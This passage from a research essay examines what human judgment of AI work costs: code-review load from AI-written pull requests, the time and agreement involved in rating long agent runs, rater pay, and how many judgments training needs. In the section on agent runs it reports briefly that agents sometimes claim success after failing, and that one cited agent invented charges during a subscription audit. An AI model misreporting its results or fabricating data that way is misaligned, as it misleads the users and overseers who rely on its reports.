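| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages are shares of a total that more than tripled. The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that each reviewer's capacity for detailed review hardly changed.

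He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. Either much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or the harm takes longer to appear. The data are not enough to tell which, because the measures do not cover security problems or code that is hard to maintain.

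The study is also evidence that time depends on more than size. After adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval and merging than other pull requests by the same programmer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think the cause was a bottleneck in review, though the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that line counts don't measure.

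Surveys suggest similar pressure elsewhere. Most reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), programmers who used AI for reviewing found review slightly harder than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that they used AI because they had more to review, rather than that AI made review harder. An AI reviewer can also add work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each.

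Data from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, seem to contradict the finding that AI-written changes take longer. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that review was ten times faster for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex than for human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones in every month studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in merging time.

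These comparisons match AI and human changes less closely than He and colleagues did. The agents' pull requests changed fewer lines on average, and people more often merged them without review, though the gap in review was narrowing. A short time to merge can mean that the change was easy to check or that nobody checked it, and timestamps alone don't show which.

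## Measured time to judge agent runs

Code reviewers mostly judge a finished product, but people who rate agent runs also get a record of how the agent did the work. That record can be far longer than the product itself.

### What a rater sees

A run begins with an instruction, such as a request to design a logo in two drawing programs. The agent then takes a series of steps, each with an action and its result. An agent that writes code or answers customers acts through commands and messages, and the results are text. An agent that operates a computer through its screen clicks and types, and each result is a screenshot. Many records also contain the reasoning the model wrote before each action. The run ends with the final state, meaning the files, database entries and sent messages the agent left behind.

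The record doesn't show all of that final state. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, note that a screenshot shows only part of a machine's state, so the effects of a wrong action can stay hidden for many steps. A rater who has the record but not the machine can't open a saved file to check it. The agent's closing message is weak evidence, because agents sometimes report success after failing.

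A rater may have to decide whether an agent followed its instructions, or find the step where it went wrong. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent was auditing subscriptions across three applications. At step 14 it skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post. A rater can tell that this run failed by comparing the memo with the payment records, but to find the cause, the rater has to trace the charges back through dozens of steps that look normal on screen.

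### Time to decide whether a run succeeded

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, and had people label 1,019 of the runs. The runs lasted from about a dozen steps to 100. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in a run and decided whether it had succeeded. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and made the final decision. The judging, including a second check of the hardest runs, took roughly 800 hours.

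The 800 hours come to about 47 minutes of human time for each run in the finished set. Each run had three readings, so one reading took at most 16 minutes on average. The true average must be lower, because the total includes the senior reviews and the time spent on runs that Sun and colleagues later discarded. Besides giving a verdict, the annotators scored successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request, and they tagged failed runs with the kinds of error that caused the failure.

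*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar time for a narrower task. The paper tests AI judges with screen recordings of people, not agents. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the two recordings matched each instruction with coherent work that didn't fit it. In one case, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the 115-step recording showed someone drawing a pentagon.

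The company that supplied the data then checked all 850 swapped pairs to confirm that each recording failed its new instruction. This took 212.5 hours, or exactly 15 minutes per pair, so the figure may be a standard allowance rather than a measured time. At that rate, the benchmark's median recording, which has 121 steps, would get about seven seconds per step. The reviewers kept every pair, so the decisions can rarely have been close.

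Checking the recordings apparently took longer than making them. The benchmark draws on 166 hours of recordings. If those hours cover the same 850 recordings, the average recording lasted about 12 minutes, and the evaluation ratio is roughly 1.3, compared with 0.27 in GDPval. The true ratio is probably lower, because the recordings leave out any time people spent planning. Still, checking a short computer task could take longer than doing it, because the reviewer has to find the screenshot that shows which option the person clicked.

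The 212.5 hours also leave out the harder part of the review, confirming successes. Lù and colleagues started with 850 recordings of people trying to do exactly what the instruction asked. After reviews and arbitration, they excluded 327 (38%) because doubts remained, leaving 523. Success is harder to confirm because a rater has to check every requirement and rule out unwanted side effects, whereas one unmet requirement is enough to show failure. In 27% of the swapped pairs, the recorded actions achieved the requested goal but also did something harmful or unwanted, such as publishing text nobody had asked for.

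Raters may therefore have to read the whole run to judge its outcome. Sun and colleagues' annotators couldn't rely on the last screen alone, because they had to mark a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the applications it was using.

### Time to examine the steps

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to check the steps in a run that an AI judge has already marked as suspicious. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed 225 runs. For each marked step, they decided whether it contained an error and whether the judge had explained the error correctly. A customer-service run took about 20 minutes and a data-analysis run about 30. The data scientists did not look for errors the judge had missed, because Pisupati and colleagues wanted to spare them the slower work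 of evaluating a run from scratch.

Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in agent runs. Annotators took about two hours per run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. An experienced engineer needs about one hour to do such a task, so the evaluation ratio is around 2. A rater who needs only a verdict can keep the ratio near 1 by redoing the task, but that doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

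Some experts judge the tests developers use on agents rather than the agents' runs. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave three experts 40 cases, each with two evaluations of the same agent written by different AI systems. Each evaluation included a plan, a set of measures and the code to run them. The experts compared the two on criteria such as the relevance of the measures and the quality of the code, without knowing which system had written which. The cost of this work belongs in the budget of a developer who wants to replace raters with software, since somebody has to judge whether the software measures the right things.

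### Agreement on outcomes and on causes

Raters usually agree about whether a run succeeded. Sun and colleagues, who don't require unanimity for a verdict, drew a set of 284 hard runs mostly from those on which their three annotators had split. More than 142 runs, or 14% of the total, must therefore have lacked a unanimous verdict, so any two annotators agreed on at most about 91% of runs.

Hu and colleagues report raw agreement of up to 98.6% and chance-corrected agreement between 0.77 and 0.88. Ten graduate researchers checked 619 failed runs against lists of pass-or-fail criteria and could inspect the agent's files and tool results as well as its screenshots. The audit also recorded the step that caused each failure, so these figures may cover more than verdicts on outcomes.

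Agreement on causes was much lower in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. Twenty-two computer science graduate students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. They knew that each run had failed, and they had factual summaries from an AI model to help them navigate the record. When two students labeled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time.

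When the students disagreed, they usually chose steps more than a few apart. Counting choices within five steps of each other as a match raises agreement only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of pairs the choices were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often, 66.1% of the time, on which role was responsible, such as the agent that planned the work or the one that carried it out.

The raw percentages exaggerate how much less raters agree on the exact step than on the outcome, because two raters guessing at random would agree half the time on success or failure but almost never on one of 145 steps. After a correction for chance, agreement on the exact step would still be near 0.4, about half the level that Hu and colleagues report for outcomes.

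Failures are hard to diagnose partly because their cause depends on what would have happened otherwise. For each suspicious step, a rater must decide whether the run would still have failed without it, whether an earlier instruction already contained the error, and whether the agent later repaired it. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. Later steps checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but kept the wrong hotel total. A rater who sees the correction could easily think the budget was now right.

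Evidence of an error also often appears many steps after the error itself. In the runs Zhang and colleagues studied, the cause of failure came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than a quarter of runs continued for over 100 steps after it. Hu and colleagues found that 60% of errors became apparent only at the final step. More than four fifths of the failures came from misreading the screen, planning badly or stopping at the wrong time, which don't usually produce error messages.

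| What the rater decided | Length of run | Minutes per judgment | Rater agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a recording fails a swapped instruction | 121 steps (median) | 15 | – | Lù and colleagues |
| Whether a run succeeded, with scores or error tags | About 12 to 100 steps | 16 at most | 91% at most | Sun and colleagues |
| Whether errors marked by an AI judge are real, customer service | – | 20 | 0.78, corrected for chance | Pisupati and colleagues |
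| The same, data analysis | – | 30 | 0.78, corrected for chance | Pisupati and colleagues |
| Which errors a programming run contains | One-hour task | 120 | – | Deshpande and colleagues, cited by Pisupati and colleagues |
| Which step caused a failure | 145 steps (median) | – | 40.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Which of two evaluations of an agent is better | – | – | 0.92, corrected for chance | Zhou and colleagues |

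The experts in the last row agreed almost perfectly, even though each case included plans, measures and code. Agreement seems to depend heavily on what the rater has to decide. Choosing between two evaluations on stated criteria leaves less room for interpretation than choosing one step out of 145.

Low agreement between raters further increases the time needed for each verdict. If a developer has two raters read each run and keeps only the labels on which they agree, then at 16 minutes per reading and 91% agreement, each verdict on an outcome takes 35 minutes of rater time. At two hours per reading and 40.3% agreement, each verdict on the cause of a failure takes almost ten hours, or 17 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two-hour figure comes from programming runs and from raters who marked every error they found. But even if both kinds of reading took the same time, lower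 agreement alone would make a verdict on the cause take more than twice as long.

For that money, the developer gets more information. A verdict of success or failure provides at most one bit, while identifying one step out of 145 could provide about seven. On these figures, a rater still provides more bits per hour by judging outcomes. A developer might pay raters to find causes anyway, because knowing that a 145-step run failed doesn't show which step to correct.

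### METR's November 2026 update

The runs in these studies are short by current standards. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the later figure measured on METR's newer tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

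Another year of growth at that rate would bring the horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A person would need 73 hours to judge one such task at GDPval's ratio, and more than three months of full-time work at the ratio of 2 for marking errors in programming runs. Nobody has measured either ratio on tasks of this length, and a developer would surely look for a cheaper method long before judging one task took three months.

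METR has to keep adding longer tasks because the old ones become too easy for newer models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to only 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

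Baselines, the measured times people take to complete new tasks, require work separate from judging. That work grows in direct proportion to task length because someone has to do the whole task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimated that baselines for 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. With two people on each of fifty 270-hour tasks, baselines would take 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of work for one person.

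METR already relies on estimates of human time for many long tasks. Cotra, who works there, wrote in March 2026 that human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured, which made the newest horizons much noisier. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might change as well.

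The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR's update also includes tasks that need human judgment, where progress is less clear. In one of these tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either the bar was lower than usefulness or the first statement is too strong, but in both cases the models did much worse than they do in coding. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

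The tenfold growth is therefore weaker evidence about the demand for human judges than it seems, because it covers tasks that software can score without a human verdict. METR had found earlier that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software scored it. OpenAI likewise reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, which fits Naam's criticism of the headline horizons. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it may stay unclear for some time how fast the work that people have to judge is getting longer.

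## What raters are paid

Judging an agent run can take hours, and the cost depends on who judges it. Pay for labeling and judging text for AI developers has ranged from under $2 an hour to an advertised $400 an hour.

### From Kenyan labelers to specialist raters

The low figure comes from early work on ChatGPT. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending text to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported from payslips and internal documents that the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama gave a higher range for its workers, $1.46 to $3.74.

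The labels trained a filter for harmful text, so these workers were not comparing chatbot answers. But like early rating, the work needed no professional training and took little time per item. Employees told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the target was 70 passages per shift.

General raters elsewhere earned more. Around 2023, Google raised base pay to $15 an hour for contractors who rate search results and ads, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. By 2024, some buyers had begun to need better-qualified people. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), the head of one AI startup said that within a couple of years his company had gone from using data at a middle-school level to needing experts.

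Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells the data they produce to AI developers, grew quickly in this market. In September 2025 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour and its rivals Scale AI and Surge AI averaged about $30, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Foody had an obvious interest in a comparison that favored Mercor. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives a Mercor average of $110 for October 2026 but doesn't name its source.

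PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports hourly rates of up to $400 in listings for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, and up to $120 for software engineers. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offers financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour for work that includes checking how a model builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals.

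### Advertised rates in December 2026

The broadest current figures come from a job board that collects listings from platforms, the companies that recruit raters. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour for 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Most rates were between $35 and $150. The listings include voice recording and transcription as well as judging, so the median doesn't show the usual pay for judging alone.

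Specialists cost more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents at $90. In law, medicine and finance, the median depends heavily on the platform.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance combined, open to US residents | $24 | $300 | 12.5 |
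| Law | $20 | $141 | 7 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 5 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 10 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 4 |

Part of this spread comes from differences in the work. Finance includes both bookkeepers and investment bankers, and the rows for single fields appear to include jobs closed to US residents. Surge AI's $300 figure is higher than any platform's median for law, medicine or finance alone. It probably reflects which jobs the board puts in the combined category more than the general price of a doctor's or lawyer's time.

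Advertised rates also don't show how much raters earn, because some listings give only a maximum, some have been up for more than a year, and none guarantees any hours. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $110 an hour, that is about 73 minutes of paid work a day. In October 2025, Mercor reported paying about the same number of contractors $1.5 million a day, which is about half an hour each at $95 an hour.

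Pay varies widely around these averages. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. One, a playwright, was making $10,000 a month, while another had applied for dozens of Mercor projects and been accepted for three. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

### The same work or more expensive workers

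"Rising pay" can mean that the same work now costs more, or that developers are buying a larger share of expensive work. An average mixes the two. If experts do a share *s* of the hours, then

$$\text{average pay} = s \times \text{expert rate} + (1 - s) \times \text{generalist rate}$$

Suppose experts earn $100 an hour, generalists earn $20, and experts do 10% of the hours. The average hourly pay is $28. If the experts' share rises to half the hours, the average rises to $60 with both rates unchanged. Even if the developer also cuts both rates by 20%, the average is $48, 71% higher than at the start.

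There is good evidence of a shift toward experts. Business Insider reports that in the fall of 2025 Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors and xAI dropped more than 500 data labelers to concentrate on higher-paid specialists. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on the British platform Prolific. This shift raises costs. The platform DataAnnotation advertises a starting rate of $25 to $30 an hour for generalists and $50 to $100 for professionals.

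Goldman's article gives a small example from 2024. CareYaya was building an AI tool to train dementia caregivers, and its labeling costs rose 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers. It tried to cut those costs by using healthcare students and professors instead.

There is little evidence that the same work has become more expensive. Mercor's average rose 16%, from $95 to $110, but a larger share of expert work could explain all of it. If its generalists earn $20 and its experts $150, for example, the average would rise that much if experts' share of the hours went from 58% to 69%. The job board's figures cover only one month, so they can't show a trend.

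The closest comparisons of the same work over time mostly show pay falling. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had paid more than 5,000 people $21 an hour for tasks that included ranking the outputs of different models. It then offered them $16 an hour on a project called Nova. A contractor who worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Mercor called the published account inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. In its email to contractors, Mercor explained the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on hours, but a contractor would have to work 31% more hours at $16 to earn the same.

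Pay fell on other projects too. One person Dzieza interviewed joined a project that was almost identical to an earlier one, but harder and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly all the interviewees who discussed Mercor said that pay fell and demands grew as projects went on. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week relays a report that effective pay on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, fell from about $50 to about $20 an hour.

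A company can also pay less for the same work without cutting the hourly rate. Dzieza describes a retail expert who wrote requests that a model would fail. Managers reduced the target time per task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At a constant hourly rate, that lowers the cost of a task by 56%.

These cases probably overstate the decline, since workers are more likely to tell a journalist about a pay cut than a raise, and the best-documented cut involved generalists. A hospital specialist's rate may have risen over the same period. But the argument that costs are rising depends on experts replacing generalists. Once experts do all the work, average pay can rise further only if experts' rates rise.

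Pay also adds less to the cost of judgment than time does. Even a lawyer at $400 an hour costs only 20 times as much as a rater at $20 an hour, while the 27-hour task in the earlier example took 219 times as long to judge as the chat comparison.

### What pushes pay up and down

Developers pay more for a particular kind of expert when those experts are scarce and other work competes for their time. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that buyers had to book mathematics and coding work weeks in advance. Demand for specialized data was also pushing Scale AI to hire more people in the United States and other Western countries. Lambert expected contractors to receive much of any price increase because they can leave for a rival platform.

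New platforms can also raise pay to attract workers from established ones, but former managers at data companies told Dzieza that the better treatment tends not to last. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, and the platforms compete for their contracts, some worth tens of millions of dollars. In Dzieza's account, a pay cut typically starts when a developer tests a batch of data and changes its instructions. The new tasks take longer than the platform assumed when it set its price, so the platform pays workers less or tells them to work faster.

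Expertise can also stop being scarce. A linguist Dzieza interviewed had steady work for a year writing questions that models couldn't answer. Late in 2025 the models began to answer nearly all of them, and the project ended. Five months later the linguist still hadn't found another project, because the platforms now wanted medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

The supply of educated people looking for work holds pay down. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Dzieza reports that in August 2025 the job site Handshake had 16% fewer postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per posting. Handshake also launched a program that year to connect job seekers with AI training work.

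Hiring abroad adds to that supply. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs listed *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, a job checking software changes made by AI agents, open to people in 16 countries, including Argentina and Ukraine. But only 18% of the board's listings are open worldwide. Foreign competition should hold down pay for programming more than for law or medicine, because a programmer in Romania can check code as well as one in Ohio, while a question about California employment law needs someone who knows that law.

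Automated screening makes it cheap to find qualified people. Mercor uses AI software to conduct a 20-minute video interview, according to Contrary Research, and Prolific gives lawyers a 10- to 15-minute test before admitting them to work that pays up to $150 an hour. Each additional interview costs a platform almost nothing, and it doesn't pay contractors who have no work, so it can approve far more people than it needs. Those people then compete for each batch of tasks.

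Confidentiality agreements weaken the raters' position further. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters who can't prove what they have done can't use their experience to ask for higher pay. When Mercor moved people to the $16 project, it paid less than the minimum wage in California and some other states, but people there kept working because they needed the money.

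### What the developer pays above the wage

A rater's wage is only part of what the developer pays. The clearest published comparison is again from Kenya, where OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama told Perrigo that the money also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The workers' figure is after tax, so the gap also includes taxes and doesn't measure profit.

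That multiple would be a poor guide to the price of expert work, because supervision and software costs don't rise in proportion to the rater's wage. Multiplying a $90 wage by six gives $540 an hour. If supervision and software instead added only the roughly $11 an hour that separated the two Kenyan figures, the developer would pay about $101. The true price is probably between these two figures and closer to $101.

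Platform profits are harder to establish. Lambert described margins in 2024 as already small and expected competition for contractors to keep them well below those of Nvidia, the chip maker. Platforms often gave discounts on a customer's first batches, so early prices may be lower than normal. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had just 30 full-time employees when its annualized revenue reached $50 million, but that doesn't show how much of the revenue went to contractors.

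Quality control adds more paid hours. On the projects Dzieza describes, workers send finished tasks to other workers for review, and some people only grade the grading criteria that others have written. Developers also buy judgments they never use. Lambert recalls that during a six-week contract for preference data at Hugging Face, the team had to keep collecting data it was not ready to use well. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data never contributes to a finished model.

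Checking, platform fees and discarded work can double the cost of a rater's time. Suppose a rater earns $90 an hour, and each hour of judging needs 15 minutes of checking by someone on the same pay. Wages are then $112.50. If the platform adds 30% for its own costs and profit, the developer pays about $146. If the developer later discards one judgment in five, each usable hour costs about $183. The checking time, markup and discard rate are assumptions, but none is extreme. At that price, one judgment of a 27-hour task would cost about $1,330, compared with $656 based on the wage alone.

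Raters are not paid for some of the time they spend, which keeps the bill for their work lower. Breaking Even This Week mentions reports of 40 hours of unpaid onboarding at Outlier. A rater who then got 100 hours of work at $50 an hour would earn about $36 an hour overall. Contractors in Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* also complained of long unpaid onboarding at Scale AI, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of US data workers.

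Some people also work unpaid during a project. Mercor tracks time with software that can deduct minutes it classes as unproductive. One contractor told Dzieza that he turned the software off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its target time. The developer gets that work for free, but the recorded times understate how long the task takes.

This arrangement depends on treating raters as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime or paid leave. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in six months, arguing that the company controls their work so closely that they are employees. If they win, platforms would have to pay for more of the training and waiting time, and would probably pass some of that cost on to developers.

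## How many judgments training needs

Longer tasks and better-paid raters make each judgment more expensive, but a developer's total bill stays the same if the number of judgments falls by the same factor. In research since 2023, small, carefully chosen datasets have sometimes matched much larger ones, which gives some reason to expect such a fall.

For *Llama 2* (2023), an early family of open chat models, Meta collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons. At $0.67 each, the cost of the two-minute chat comparison in the earlier example, the wages would come to about $950,000. The same money would buy about 14,200 judgments at $67 each, or about 1,450 at $656 each, the cost of judging a 27-hour task. If 1,450 good judgments are enough to train on, the total cost doesn't have to rise.

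The common assumption is still that training needs a large number of judgments. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for training a reward model, with three raters per pair.

### LIMA and the claim that alignment is shallow

The best-known evidence for small datasets comes from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They started with a Meta model trained only to predict text, and trained it further on 1,000 requests, each paired with a good answer. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

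Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the model's answers, but training on more varied requests and higher-quality answers did.

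Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

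"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also acknowledges that writing such examples takes a lot of effort and is hard to scale up, and that the LIMA model was less reliable than commercial models. The model gave safe responses to only 6 of 10 requests with malicious intent.

Example answers, which are separate from human judgments, usually cost more. In GDPval, writing an answer takes almost four times as long as judging one. A thousand expert answers to 27-hour tasks would cost $2.4 million at $90 an hour, more than twice the wages for all of Llama 2's comparisons. LIMA avoided most of this cost because three quarters of its answers were already online. Developers can find long pieces of finished software online, but few confidential legal or medical files.

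Meta's experience with Llama 2 supports LIMA on examples but not on judgments. According to *Llama 2*, the team set aside millions of outside examples, got better results from fewer, higher-quality ones, and stopped collecting at 27,540. By then the model's answers were often as good as the ones raters wrote, so the team put more of its raters' time into comparisons. It collected 51 times as many comparisons as examples, and the reward model was still improving with more data.

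### Reasoning from a thousand examples

LIMA mainly tested chat. Two papers from early 2025 tried the same approach on competition mathematics, where style alone does not produce a correct answer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They selected 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to train the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tested the trained model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition.

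| Training examples | AIME score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |
| 800,000 from DeepSeek's R1 model, used to train a similar model | 72.6% |

The exam has only 30 problems, so the gap between the model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples and the one trained on all 59,000 is a single problem. But the model trained on 800,000 examples solved about seven more than the one trained on 1,000, so careful selection did not make large datasets unnecessary.

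In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on the same exam. The same starting model scored 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples from another collection.

Both results depend on what the model could already do. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, on their 817 examples, it scored 10.0%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, notes that s1 and LIMO also started from versions of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions. The counts of 1,000 and 817 don't include the data from that earlier training.

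They also leave out the cost of the stronger models that supplied the answers. Gemini wrote all the reasoning in s1, and an AI grader marked only 53.6% of the selected answers as correct. Ye and colleagues used AI models to filter tens of millions of problems and took many of their solutions from R1 and other models, though they also studied the solutions themselves. A company that trails the leaders can copy this method cheaply, but a company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from. The leaders' need for human judgment is therefore the one that would limit progress.

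Later papers disagree about whether a thousand examples is enough, even when a stronger model supplies them. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that performance kept improving up to 500,000 examples, even when the researchers picked them at random, and *OpenThoughts* (2025) found gains as its dataset grew to 1.2 million. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover after someone inserted misleading steps into their reasoning. LIMO's model did worst of those tested, although it solved problems well by itself. In follow-up experiments, models trained on little data were not always worse at recovering, but their results varied much more.

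The results for agents conflict in the same way. *LIMI* (2025) reports that 78 carefully chosen examples of agent work produced a better agent than datasets of up to 10,000. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that performance did not level off as training examples increased. Its smaller model solved 26.3% of a set of programming tasks after training on 31,600 examples and 39.7% after 100,000. Both findings could be right if a few examples can bring out abilities that a strong model already has, while a small model still has to learn them.

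*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) gives a mathematical account of when a selected subset beats the full dataset, which depends on how much data there is and how good it is. A result from one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another. When a model writes the examples, a larger dataset mostly requires more computing rather than more of raters' time.

### Small sets of preference comparisons

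Datasets of human preferences give more direct evidence, since people do the judging. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) released *HelpSteer2*, a set of 10,681 pairs of answers that raters had scored for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They trained a reward model on these scores, and in tests it gave the better of two answers the higher score 88.8% of the time. The same starting model reached only 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset with more than ten times as many comparisons.

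The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets differ in other ways. HH-RLHF's answers came from older, weaker models, and its raters only picked the better answer, while HelpSteer2's raters gave each answer five separate scores. A reward model can learn from those scores that a long answer is not necessarily helpful.

HelpSteer2 also took far more judgments than its size suggests. At least three raters scored each answer, two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly, and the vendor had people review each rating at least twice. Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all ratings. If they kept three for each of the 21,362 answers, raters would have produced about 128,000 ratings, or 12 per pair. Each rater scored both answers in a pair, so each pair would have been read about six times.

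If each reading cost $656, a dataset like this would cost about $42 million, rather than the $7 million calculated from 10,681 judgments. Extra raters therefore use up some of the saving from a small dataset. They seemed to help, as chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after clearer instructions, more checking and the removal of ratings that disagreed.

### Choosing which answers to compare

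A developer can also need fewer judgments by choosing more informative pairs of answers for raters to compare. If the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative, and the two answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a rater's choice between them gives the reward model almost no information.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a training method around this idea. For each request, the language model writes 16 answers. The reward model includes 100 small networks that separately predict which answer a rater would choose. The method picks the pair of answers on which those predictions vary most, asks for a judgment, and updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 judgments. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched standard training with 200,000. Earlier methods of this kind had reportedly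 cut the number of judgments needed by a factor of two to five.

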